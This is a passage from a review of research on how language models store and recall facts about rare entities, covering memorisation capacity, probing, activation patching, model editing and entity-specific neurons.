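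These biographies are unusually good training data because each is full of facts that the test covers. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in junk text that made up seven-eighths of the tokens, the capacity for facts with 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20, which would leave about 0.05 bits per parameter. More repetition recovered most of the loss. Compared with 100 exposures and no junk, capacity was lower by a factor of 3 at 300 exposures and by a factor of only 1.3 at 1,000.

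Putting a special token in front of the useful biographies reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. The models learned to prioritize text with this token without explicit instruction, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a web domain such as Wikipedia's could have the same effect. Storing a rare fact therefore takes both parameters and repetitions, but the number of repetitions depends on the surrounding text, so a model may store one fact much better than another that is mentioned equally often.

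The model's design also matters more when the model sees each fact fewer times. At 1,000 exposures, GPT-2 and the newer LLaMA and Mistral designs reached about the same capacity, and so did a GPT-2 without MLP layers. At 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as LLaMA and Mistral, mainly because they use a variant of the MLP that is harder to train. Removing the MLPs from GPT-2 cut its capacity at 100 exposures by a factor of more than 1.5. Attention layers alone can reach 2 bits per parameter, so a search limited to MLP neurons could miss rare entities.

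Allen-Zhu (2025), a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, compared more designs at 100 exposures, on 50,000 to 2 million biographies. Adding "Canon layers", which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it, raised the capacity of a LLaMA-type transformer by 10–15%. When every design had these layers, linear models, which compress the earlier text into a fixed-size state, stored about 40% more than transformers but were much worse at multi-step reasoning. Allen-Zhu interprets such differences as differences in learning speed, and uses 100 exposures because 1,000 would hide most of them.

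More computation with the same parameters doesn't seem to help a model store more facts. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compared ordinary models of 1 to 40 million parameters with models that run through the same layers four times. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter. The looped models were better at combining stored facts.

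### Other estimates of capacity

Morris and colleagues got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, by training transformers on random strings of tokens. These strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, compared with the roughly 7 terabytes of text in its training set.

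Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise individual passages until their capacity is full. With still more data, they store less about particular passages and rely more on patterns that apply to many. This roughly matches the budget calculations for toy networks, and it suggests that a fact found in only one passage is less likely to be stored as the training data grows.

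Estimates from other experiments differ by a factor of more than four. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter in small transformers that had to memorise random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the undisclosed sizes of models from the facts they can recall, uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The tasks differ enough to explain some of this gap. Continuing a memorised string may be easier than recalling a birthday from a name alone, because the earlier part of the string is an exact cue.

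Training methods also matter. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, small networks saw each fact up to 40,000 times, and an automated search tuned many training settings for each data set size. When the search could adjust only the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters outside the embedding table needed to store the facts grew faster than the number of facts. With the full search, it grew far more slowly than the number of facts. The paper makes a related objection to Lu and colleagues' (2024) estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters. That estimate comes from runs of 50 to 200 passes through the data, although recall was still improving at up to 1,000. A low measured capacity may therefore mean that the model needed more or better training.

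### The same bit count for different kinds of storage

The 2026 networks give every entity its own token, so each entity has its own row of numbers in the embedding table. The largest data set has 49,920 random facts about 16,640 entities. The smallest network that could memorise them had a width of only 19, with about 316,000 parameters in the embedding table and 4,617 everywhere else. Nearly all of the storage was thus in the entities' individual rows. The networks for the six largest data sets stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, counting all parameters.

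Allen-Zhu and Li's models have no such rows, because each name consists of several tokens that also occur in other people's names. These models must store facts about one person in weights that they also use for others. Yet they too stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, so a bit count doesn't show whether a model keeps separate weights for each entity.

The figure of 47.6 bits per person is even less informative about the activations. A row that belongs to one entity can still be a sum of vectors for shared answers, as in the construction by Ravfogel and colleagues, and shared weights could produce a separate direction for each person. The figure is the same in all these cases because it depends only on how many values each detail could have had.

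The count rules out designs that need too many parameters. The figure of 27 parameters shows that a full model cannot have a separate neuron for each person, though a model with spare capacity could.

### Filed under the name or under the sentence

A model may store a fact but be unable to use it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions and answers about half of them. They then tested whether it could answer the same questions about the other half.

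When each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the model could recite the training text almost perfectly after 540 passes but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which came directly after the name in every biography. A larger model and 1,350 passes did not solve the problem. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Accuracy was 41% when only the wording varied across the five biographies and 70% when only the sentence order varied.

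To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained nearly linear probes on the model's last layer to predict each attribute from different points in a biography. In the model trained with one biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where it became almost perfect. In the model trained with five varied biographies per person, probes predicted all six attributes almost perfectly from the first point tested, which came after the person's name and before any of the attributes. The failure on the first model suggests that the probes succeeded on the second by reading stored facts, not by memorising the people.

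The first model had apparently learned something like "born on 2 October 1996, studied communications at MIT, therefore works at Meta". It stored the employer under a combination of the preceding details, which a question containing only the name didn't provide. This representation is compositional, but not usefully so, because its parts are whatever details came earlier in the text. If the history of an obscure street appears only on one web page and fifty word-for-word copies of it, a model might have the same problem despite the repetition.

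Varied training text leads the model to encode a person's facts together at their name, but this doesn't show that the person has a dedicated representation. The probe applies the same weights for "works at Meta" to everyone, so its success means that the activation after the name encodes values that many people share. The activation might also contain a component specific to that person, but these probes could not have detected it.

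When the training data included "celebrities" with many differently worded biographies, the model became much better at answering questions about people with only one. Training on questions along with the biographies also helped. The model then reached 86.6% accuracy on people whose questions it had never seen, even though each had only one biography. A rare entity can apparently benefit from ways of storing and retrieving facts that the model learned from other text.

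### The delay before a model learns any individual facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked this process while training an eight-layer transformer on similar biographies. They tested the model's knowledge of each person with sentence templates it had not seen used for that person, so it couldn't succeed by reciting training sentences.

The model learned in three phases. It first learned how common each value was, for example which cities people tend to be born in, and did as well as possible without knowing anything about individuals. Its performance then plateaued for a long time, almost in proportion to the number of people. It began to connect particular people with their attributes only after this plateau.

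During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to where it needs the answer. Zucchet and colleagues demonstrated this by training a new model with attention patterns copied from one that had finished the plateau, and the new model had no plateau. Without suitable patterns, an error in predicting a birthday does little to change how the model processes the name.

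This makes a simple exposure count misleading. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that a model retains little of what it reads before the plateau ends, so a hundred early mentions of a person may teach it less than a hundred late ones. They also varied how unequally people appeared, making the i-th most common person's frequency proportional to 1/i^α. The plateau was shortest for α between 0.6 and 0.8, because the model could develop its recall mechanism on a few frequent people. After the plateau, however, the rarest people slowed learning. Training on a small group first and then on everyone equally worked better than any fixed distribution they compared it with.

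In a model trained on ordinary text, exposure to common entities probably ends the plateau early. The model can then apply attention patterns it learned from London, Paris and thousands of other places to a street in Camden. It must still see mentions of that street to learn facts about it.

Adding people to a trained model is harder. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new individuals, it rapidly lost much of its knowledge of the old ones before it had learned much about the new ones. The damage was probably in the MLPs, because the attention patterns stayed stable and a small MLP without attention showed the same kind of loss. This is some evidence against storage in a separate neuron for each person, since new people could then be added without changing what was stored about the old ones. Directions in superposition would be vulnerable to this loss because they share neurons,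 as would combinations of broader features.

When the model began to learn real facts, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people it had never seen. It was less confident on average about these unfamiliar people than about people from its training data, but it no longer based its answers on how common each answer was overall. A fluent, specific answer about an obscure person is therefore poor evidence that the model has stored anything about them.

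### Rare facts in ordinary text

Researchers can't control how often a fact appears in ordinary training text, so they have to count its appearances or use a substitute. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) identified the entities in several large training sets and, for each quiz question, counted the documents that mention both the question's entities and the answer's. Models with up to 176 billion parameters were more accurate when there were more such documents, and the study reports a causal effect as well as a correlation. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the study estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text.

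Most quizzes contain few obscure questions, so *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced a data set called PopQA that includes more of them. Its questions are made from random Wikidata facts of 16 kinds. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, and a template for each relation turns the fact into a question. Every question is linked to a Wikidata entry, so researchers can look up how popular its subject is and compare accuracy across levels of popularity.

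Popularity is easier to obtain than a document count, especially for models whose developers don't publish the training data, but it is a cruder measure. A village's Wikipedia page may get few readers even though the village appears in hundreds of census tables. Neither measure captures how varied the mentions are, which accounted for the difference between 9.7% and 96.6% in the biography experiments.

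The results from 2022 are now mainly of historical interest. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished whether a fact is encoded from whether it is known, which a single accuracy score combines. A fact counts as encoded if the model can supply it when given the original passage up to the missing words, either by continuing the passage or by answering a question at the end of it. It counts as known if the model can answer four questions about it without the passage. Two ask for the object and two ask in reverse for the subject, such as which band first performed at a given club. The model answered each item eight times and had to be right in more than half of the gradable answers.

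They used page views as a stand-in for rarity and compared the least-viewed fifth of the pages with the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, had these results:

| | Least-viewed fifth | Most-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts known without reasoning first | 63.3% | 84.6% |

The model could complete nearly all of the obscure facts in their original context, but it would have failed at least one of the four questions on about 40% of them. The gap between obscure and popular facts was about 5 points for encoding and 21 for recall. The other leading models had the same pattern. Popularity made a much larger difference to encoding in smaller models, such as the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's open Gemma 3. Within Gemma 3, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters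 to 23% with 27 billion.

This fits the capacity experiments, in which models with more parameters stored more facts, but it doesn't show that leading models have stored nearly everything. Even the least-viewed fifth of the things tested have Wikipedia articles. Developers tend to include Wikipedia in training data, and many websites copy it. The test leaves out far rarer things, such as a street with no article and four mentions in old newspapers.

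### Facts that a model has stored but does not state

Of the 2,150 facts, the leading models encoded 95–98% but could not directly recall 26–34%. Some of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds once in either of two tasks, but it doesn't count as known if the model fails any of four questions. The passage before the missing words, which is about 100 words long, might also help the model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts.

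Two further results suggest that reasoning before answering does more than improve a model's guesses. When allowed to reason, models designed for it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but not directly recalled. The figure was at most about 20% for facts they had not encoded. Better guessing alone should have helped by more similar amounts in both cases. Reasoning also helped most with obscure facts, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points, compared with 11 for popular ones.

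GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. In multiple-choice form, however, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for nearly all the models, so the difficulty was in producing the answer rather than recognising it.

Rewording the questions made no significant difference, but providing the surrounding passage helped. Similarly, when invented people had only a single biography, the model could supply their employers only after the preceding sentences. Models may store many rare facts in a form tied to the few texts that contain them, but Calderon and colleagues examined only the models' answers, not their internals.

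In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) examined the activations of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to every question. They then compared several ways of ranking the answers. Some used only the model's output, such as the probability it gave to an answer, or to the word "True" when asked whether the answer was right. The other used a linear probe, trained on other questions, to predict from the model's activations whether an answer was correct.

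The study measured knowledge by pairing right answers with wrong ones and calculating the share of pairs in which the right answer ranked higher. The probe scored higher than the best output-based method for every model and kind of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2.

One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. In 1,000 attempts it never answered "Volvo Buses", yet the probe ranked that answer first. For 9% of the questions, as with this one, the model never produced a correct answer, but the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one when Gekhman and colleagues added it to the list.

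Some of these could be luck, since a random ranking would also sometimes put the true answer first, particularly when the list is short. The probe might also respond to the fact that the model didn't generate the added answer. But neither possibility explains the gap in the overall rankings very well, because these include many questions for which the model did generate right answers. The experiment shows that the activations contain information about which answer is correct once somebody has supplied the candidates. It doesn't locate a representation of the Volvo B58, because the probe uses one general signal of correctness for all questions.

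A model's token probabilities can contain knowledge that its reply doesn't show. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) found that when models replied that they were unsure, the correct answer was often among the tokens they ranked as most likely.

A model's failure to state a fact is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't stored it, especially for rare facts, where recall falls furthest behind storage. The evidence is stronger if the model also can't complete the original passage, pick the answer from a list or find it after reasoning. Even then, a probe trained on the model's activations might rank the right answer first.

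## Interventions that trace how a model recalls a fact about an entity

A probe can show that a model's activations contain an answer, but not that the model uses it to reply. To test that, researchers change the activations while the model processes a prompt and check whether its reply changes.

### Swapping activations between two prompts

A capable model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German" and the same prompt about Bill Gates with "English". In activation patching, a researcher saves a vector from the Merkel run, such as the one at the last token of her name after layer 8, and writes it over the vector in the same place in the Gates run. The remaining layers then run as usual. If the output changes to "German", the saved vector contained enough information to determine the answer. The reverse swap, which puts a Gates vector into the Merkel run, tests whether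 the model needs the original vector to output "German".

By repeating the swap at every layer and token, researchers can map where the decisive information is. The map doesn't show what form the information takes, because patching moves the whole vector. The answer would change whether the vector contained a direction for Merkel that later layers use to look up her language or only shared features such as "German" and "politician".

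### From a name to an answer in three stages

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, describe the account of factual recall that most researchers have worked with. In this account, early attention layers combine information from the tokens of a name at its last token, and early MLPs then add attributes of the person or thing at that position. Attention in later layers picks out the requested attribute and copies it to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token.

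Much of the evidence comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on about 1,200 prompts that each model answered correctly. One experiment prevented the last token of the prompt from attending to the entity's name over a band of neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation (such as "mother tongue of"), lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

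"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" examines the vector at the name's last token by multiplying it by the model's output matrix, which normally turns final activations into scores for the next token. For the pianist Ferruccio Busoni, the highest-scoring tokens in GPT-J included "music", "piano", "composition" and "violin". The paper also measures what share of the top 50 tokens appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to almost 50%. For the average embedding of a name's tokens, it was only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the layers must add most of these attributes. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

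Busoni's vector looks like a combination of broad features, but this method would have trouble detecting a direction that the model used only for him. The vocabulary has a token for "piano" but none for Busoni, so such a direction would not show up as a recognisable word.

For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the model's answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer at the end of the prompt. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the vector at the name, so attention was selecting it from many candidates. In 30.2% of these extractions, the weights of a single attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) linked a token of the name to the answer. The model therefore seems to store some facts in attention as well as in the MLPs.

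The roles of MLPs and attention in recalling facts also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models, but finds that Qwen-based models rely more on attention.

### Why editing a fact doesn't locate it

An older method, causal tracing, had already drawn attention to the MLPs at the name's tokens. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in 2022 in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They added random noise to the name's embeddings and restored the original activations a few layers at a time. When the prompt asked which city the Space Needle is in, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Causal tracing locates the fact in the layers where restoring the activations brings the probability back.

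The same work introduced ROME, which changes a fact by editing a single MLP layer. It treats the layer's second matrix, W₂, as a lookup table like the associative memories described earlier. Let k be the neuron outputs at the last token of the name, and let v be an MLP output that would make the model give the new answer. ROME replaces W₂ with

W₂ + (v − W₂k) qᵀ

where q is a vector with q·k = 1, so that multiplying the new matrix by k gives v. For another subject with neuron outputs k′, the result changes by (v − W₂k)(q·k′). The edit leaves that subject alone only if q·k′ is close to zero. ROME therefore chooses a q that gives little weight to patterns common in ordinary text. An edit that moves Paris to another country can then leave Marseille in France, provided that something about the pattern for Paris is unusual enough. This could be a component that the model uses only for Paris, or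 an uncommon mixture of shared ones.

A successful edit is poor evidence that the edited weights held the original fact, because edits don't reliably work better where tracing locates the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing did predict success on an editing task designed to closely resemble it, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

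### How early MLPs look up an athlete's sport

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work out neuron by neuron how early MLPs retrieve a fact. They studied Pythia 2.8B, which could recall whether each of 1,500 athletes played baseball, basketball or American football. A person's name gives little indication of their sport, so the model must have memorised most of these facts.

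For athletes with two-token names, *Fact Finding* reduced the lookup of an athlete's sport to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons. The input was the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname, and a linear map could read the sport from the output with 86% accuracy. The MLP layers must compute something nonlinear, because a linear function of the input cannot pick out Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan while excluding Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. For the same reason, a neuron reading a compositional code for color and shape cannot select only black circles and white triangles.

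Their first hypothesis was that individual neurons detect a full name, for example by activating only when "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together, and then write out everything the model knows about that person. Each athlete could have several such neurons, and each neuron could serve several athletes. This would have been close to a dedicated representation in superposition, but three experiments counted against it:

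- Cutting the connections between the five layers reduced performance, although each neuron should have been able to work directly from the name.
- Nine facts about Michael Jordan depended mostly on different neurons.
- The neurons that contributed directly to the sport did little of the work of combining the two names. In the median case, only about 23% of the extra response to the full name arose in the neuron itself, and the rest came from earlier layers.

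Under the second hypothesis, the first few layers turn each name into an almost random vector, nearly perpendicular to the vectors for all other names, and later layers look up the sport from it. "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Smith" would then have unrelated patterns, as objects can in the dense code. Consistent with this, the MLP outputs had lost about 60–70% of the input's linear structure. But a probe's accuracy at predicting the sport of athletes outside its training set improved gradually through these layers, which would not happen if the vectors were random. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown combinations of first name and surname, whereas a purely random scheme would process both the same way. Nanda and colleagues rejected the strict version of this hypothesis but could not rule out a partial one.

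One neuron did have a fairly clear role, responding more to baseball players than to other athletes. Replacing its output with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Other researchers have reported neurons for single entities, but this one tracked a sport. It also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links".

Nanda and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to a remainder test. From each athlete's vector, they subtracted everything that a weighted sum of the other athletes' vectors could reproduce, then applied the baseball neuron to what was left. When they compared a baseball player with an athlete from another sport, the neuron responded more to the baseball player about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This might mean that each athlete's vector has its own component that the model uses to look up the sport. However,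 the vectors are noisy, so even 1,500 of them may not fully capture a shared "plays baseball" direction, and part of that direction could have survived the subtraction. They concluded that the result was inconclusive.

In a companion post, Google DeepMind's researchers argue that the intermediate steps of the lookup may have no more interpretable description. They distinguish macrofeatures, which many examples share, from microfeatures, which are specific to one example or a few, such as being Michael Jordan. In pure memorisation, no macrofeature available before the lookup helps to predict the answer. For instance, knowing that an athlete's first name is George doesn't help to predict their sport. The intermediate steps can then contain only irrelevant macrofeatures and arbitrary mixtures of microfeatures. One could describe a neuron exactly with a sum that begins 3 × "LeBron James" + 1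 × "Aaron Judge", but this would only list its output for every athlete.

If this is right, a model might represent a rare entity during the lookup with neither a dedicated direction nor a readable combination of broad features, and add shared features such as "plays basketball" only afterwards. This doesn't have to happen, because a neuron for each athlete would also solve the task and would be easy to read. The argument also applies fully only to pure memorisation. Google DeepMind's researchers point out that many real facts can be partly guessed, for example from the cultural origin of a name, and a model could use broad features to make those guesses.

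The athletes' sports would also take up only a tiny share of what these layers could store. At two bits per parameter, the sports of all 1,500 athletes would fit into about 1,200 parameters, and each of the 50,000 neurons has more than four times that many weights. The neurons must therefore mostly do other things, which makes the lookup hard to isolate.

### Answers that add up from several sources

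In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) examined the later stage, in which the same Pythia model turns the enriched name into an answer. They could calculate how much each attention head added to the score of each possible answer because next-token scores are nearly a linear function of the residual stream.

Researchers found several kinds of contribution to a model's answer when a prompt asks which country the Colosseum is in. "Subject heads" attend to the name and raise the scores of things associated with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. "Relation heads" attend to "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, such as Italy and Spain, whatever the subject is. Some heads do both, and the MLPs at the end of the prompt also raise the scores of countries in general. Most of these contributions would not give the right answer alone, but Italy gets the highest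 total score because both the subject and the relation raise it.

Subject heads raise the scores of a subject's attributes even when the prompt asks for something else. For example, one head raises the score of "basketball" when the prompt mentions Michael Jordan, even if the question is about his country. Individual heads tend to specialise in a category of attribute, such as sports or countries, and often raise the scores of closely related answers, like "basketball" and "NBA", together. So the final stage of recall seems to rely largely on attributes that many entities share, whatever happened in the earlier layers.

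This account suggests that if a model has stored little about a rare entity, such as an obscure village, the subject heads would contribute little, while the relation heads would still promote countries. The model would then name a plausible country unrelated to the village, much as small models early in training answer from the relation alone. Chughtai and colleagues did not test this, since they used only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions.

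The mechanism also works only from a name to its attributes. Producing a name from a description is a separate task, and current models generally use different matrices to read tokens and to predict them. This may partly explain why GPT-5 did worse when it had to supply the subject of a fact. A search could therefore find the direction a model uses to recognise an entity but miss the one it uses to produce the entity's name.

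### Kobe Bryant and the latents for his team, city and state

A sparse autoencoder lets researchers switch off part of a vector instead of replacing all of it. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They switched off each active latent in turn and measured how much the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. The five latents with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and Bryant's team, the Lakers.

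The answer thus depended on a latent for Bryant and on latents for the Lakers, Los Angeles and California, whose names don't appear in the prompt. The Lakers latent ranked only 70th by activation strength on that prompt, and the California latent 97th. For a prompt about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers latents again had the largest effects, while those for California and Los Angeles had little.

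A model might produce this pattern by recognising Bryant through a dedicated direction and then deriving his team, city and state. However, switching off the Bryant latent also removes any part of its direction that overlaps with "basketball" or "Lakers". The effect on the answer could come from that part, since Templeton and colleagues did not subtract the broader directions first. They also call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". For some other prompts, the latents with the largest effects mainly reflected the words of the prompt or the upcoming answer. Bryant is also far from rare, and even the smallest of their three dictionaries, with about a million latents, has a latent for him.

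### Several routes to the same fact

Hochman and colleagues asked which layers a model needs to prepare a name for a particular question. They used two operations, locking and isolating. To lock a layer, they take the vectors at the name's tokens after that layer and copy them into all higher layers, so the name gets no further processing. The path of needed layers ends at the earliest layer they can lock with the model still answering correctly, which is layer 9 in their Merkel example.

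Isolating tests whether the model can skip some of the layers before that point. For a candidate path through layers 4 and 8, layer 4 receives the original embeddings of "Angela Merkel" and layer 8 receives the output of layer 4. The skipped layers get activations from the Bill Gates prompt. If the model still outputs "German", the answer doesn't depend on Merkel's information in those layers. The search starts from the embeddings and always makes the longest jump that preserves the answer. With Merkel, jumping to layer 5 produced the wrong answer, jumping to layer 4 worked, and the next jump was to layer 8.

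They then searched again without requiring the path to end so early, which can reveal an alternative path through deeper layers. The experiment used 2,000 prompts for each of two models, all with one-token answers that the model got right:

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average end of the primary path | layer 4.61 | layer 7.97 |
| Average length of the primary path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
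| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average end of the alternative path | layer 13.93 | layer 18.06 |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

The lengths include the embedding layer, and the two values of 7.97 for Qwen measure different quantities and are equal by coincidence. Most facts needed several layers of processing, though two-thirds of the primary paths in LLaMA skipped no layers. For about a third of the prompts in each model, Hochman and colleagues could also build a working hybrid path by joining the start of one path to the end of the other.

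If a model recalls a fact in several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, whether or not the fact is stored there. This may explain why tracing is a poor guide to editing. Multi-step recall also complicates the removal test, because the model may be able to build the required information at another layer.

The vector at the end of the path does not always contain everything the model needs to recall the fact. When later layers received this vector but earlier ones had another entity's activations, LLaMA failed on 44.5% of its primary paths and Qwen on 56.05%. In these cases, the computation at later tokens apparently also depended on the name's activations at intermediate stages. Inspecting a single layer could therefore miss part of what the model uses to recall a fact.

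Hochman and colleagues also tested whether the vector identifies the entity by name at some point during recall. They took the vector at the last token of a name and inserted it into a different prompt, which listed other names and began each description by repeating the name, as in "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East". If the inserted vector identified Merkel in a form the model could use there, the model should write out "Angela Merkel". They inserted the vector from each layer on a path at every layer of the new prompt. The full name appeared for only 12.9% of primary paths in LLaMA and 9.1% in Qwen, and for even fewer alternative paths.

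A model can evidently retrieve an attribute of an entity without first forming a vector from which this method can recover the entity's name. This is evidence against the simple view that the model first identifies the entity and then looks up facts about it. It is weaker evidence against dedicated directions, because a direction for Merkel could help the model look up facts about her without making it output her name in an unrelated prompt.

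The search takes the longest jump at each step instead of trying every combination of layers, so it probably misses many paths. The experiment also doesn't show that models use the alternative paths in normal operation, and Hochman and colleagues suggest that these could be leftovers from training. The depth of the paths also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received a copy of the preceding Merkel vector instead of Gates's activations, path lengths changed little, but the paths ended later on average, at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in LLaMA and at layer 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen.

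### When the relation and the entity take effect

The answer also depends on when the model combines the entity with the requested relation. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, patched the prompt's last token in four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. Suppose the first prompt is about the capital of France and the second is about the language of Japan. Patching from the second prompt into the first at a middle layer tends to produce "French", which combines the second prompt's relation with the first prompt's entity. Patching at a late layer tends to produce "Japanese". The relation began to control the output 10–16 layers before the entity did.

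When Agarwal patched the token for the entity itself, the answer followed the new entity in 90–100% of early-layer cases, so the delay doesn't mean that the model recognises the entity late. This high rate is unsurprising, because swapping a word's vector near the first layer is almost the same as typing a different word. The middle-layer result is more informative about the form of the representation, because it shows that the model represents a relation such as "language of" separately enough to apply it to another entity. The model's representation of a question about an entity is therefore compositional, even if its representation of the entity is not.

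The order of the steps in recall depends on the type of model. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) studied models that fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text and can attend to tokens on both sides. In LLaDA-8B, the first attention layer carries the wording of the relation to the entity's position. Letting the entity's tokens attend only to the relation in that layer preserved 84% of the layer's effect on recall. The next eight MLPs then used the combined entity and relation information to retrieve the fact. Dream-7B worked the same way.

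In such models, the vector at "Angela Merkel" depends almost from the start on whether the question is about her language or her birthplace. Guo and colleagues describe the possible vectors for one fact as a region instead of a point. These vectors might all still share a component for Merkel, but a search that uses only one kind of question could include part of the question's representation in what it identifies as the entity's.

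Ordinary language models can also mix the two if the relation comes first, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". Most of Hochman and colleagues' prompts had this order. They compared it with the opposite order and found no strong trend, but the samples were small.

### How rarely these experiments use rare entities

The studies by Geva, Hase and Hochman and their colleagues all draw on CounterFact, a set of factual prompts that Meng and colleagues compiled. It includes some fairly obscure subjects, such as Edwin of Northumbria, a seventh-century king, but all three studies pool these with famous subjects in their main results. Chughtai and colleagues used only 106 prompts, mostly about subjects like Isaac Newton, LeBron James and the Eiffel Tower. Agarwal's entities are countries, everyday words and chemical elements. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual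 Recall in Language Models*, consider how often an entity appears in the training text, but their questions are about the capitals of countries. The 1,500 athletes probably include the least famous people in this group of studies, and researchers failed to explain how the model looks up facts about them.

The usual way of choosing prompts widens the gap. Most of these experiments keep only facts that the model outputs correctly, because a swap can't change a correct answer that the model doesn't produce. This filter is most likely to remove facts about rare entities, even when the model has stored them.

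Tests on rare entities might also need to compare entities that are more alike. Swapping Merkel for Gates changes nationality, profession, sex and much else, so broad features could account for the whole effect. Two residential streets of the same age in Camden would share most of their broad features. If a model can give the year a house burned down on each street, researchers could swap the streets' vectors. If the years also swapped, the small difference between the vectors would have to be enough to determine the answer. That difference could consist of a direction for each street, narrower features shared with other streets, or just traces of the tokens in the streets' names. Researchers could test these possibilities by swapping one part of the difference at a time.

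## Single neurons that respond to one entity

Google DeepMind's researchers found evidence against neurons dedicated to individual athletes in Pythia 2.8B, but other groups have reported single neurons that respond to one person or place. Such neurons would make rare entities fairly easy to find, because a model has a fixed number of neurons and anyone with access to its weights can check each one, whereas its activation space has infinitely many possible directions.

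### Grandmother cells in the brain

Neuroscientists have argued about the same possibility for decades. Around 1969 the cognitive scientist Jerry Lettvin coined the term "grandmother cell" for a hypothetical neuron that responds to one's grandmother and nothing else. The idea was at first mostly a joke, but researchers later found similar neurons in epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures. Quiroga (2005) describes one neuron that responded only to three completely different pictures of Bill Clinton. According to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014), the best-known example responded to seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other people, animals and places. Such neurons can also respond to a person's written or spoken name.

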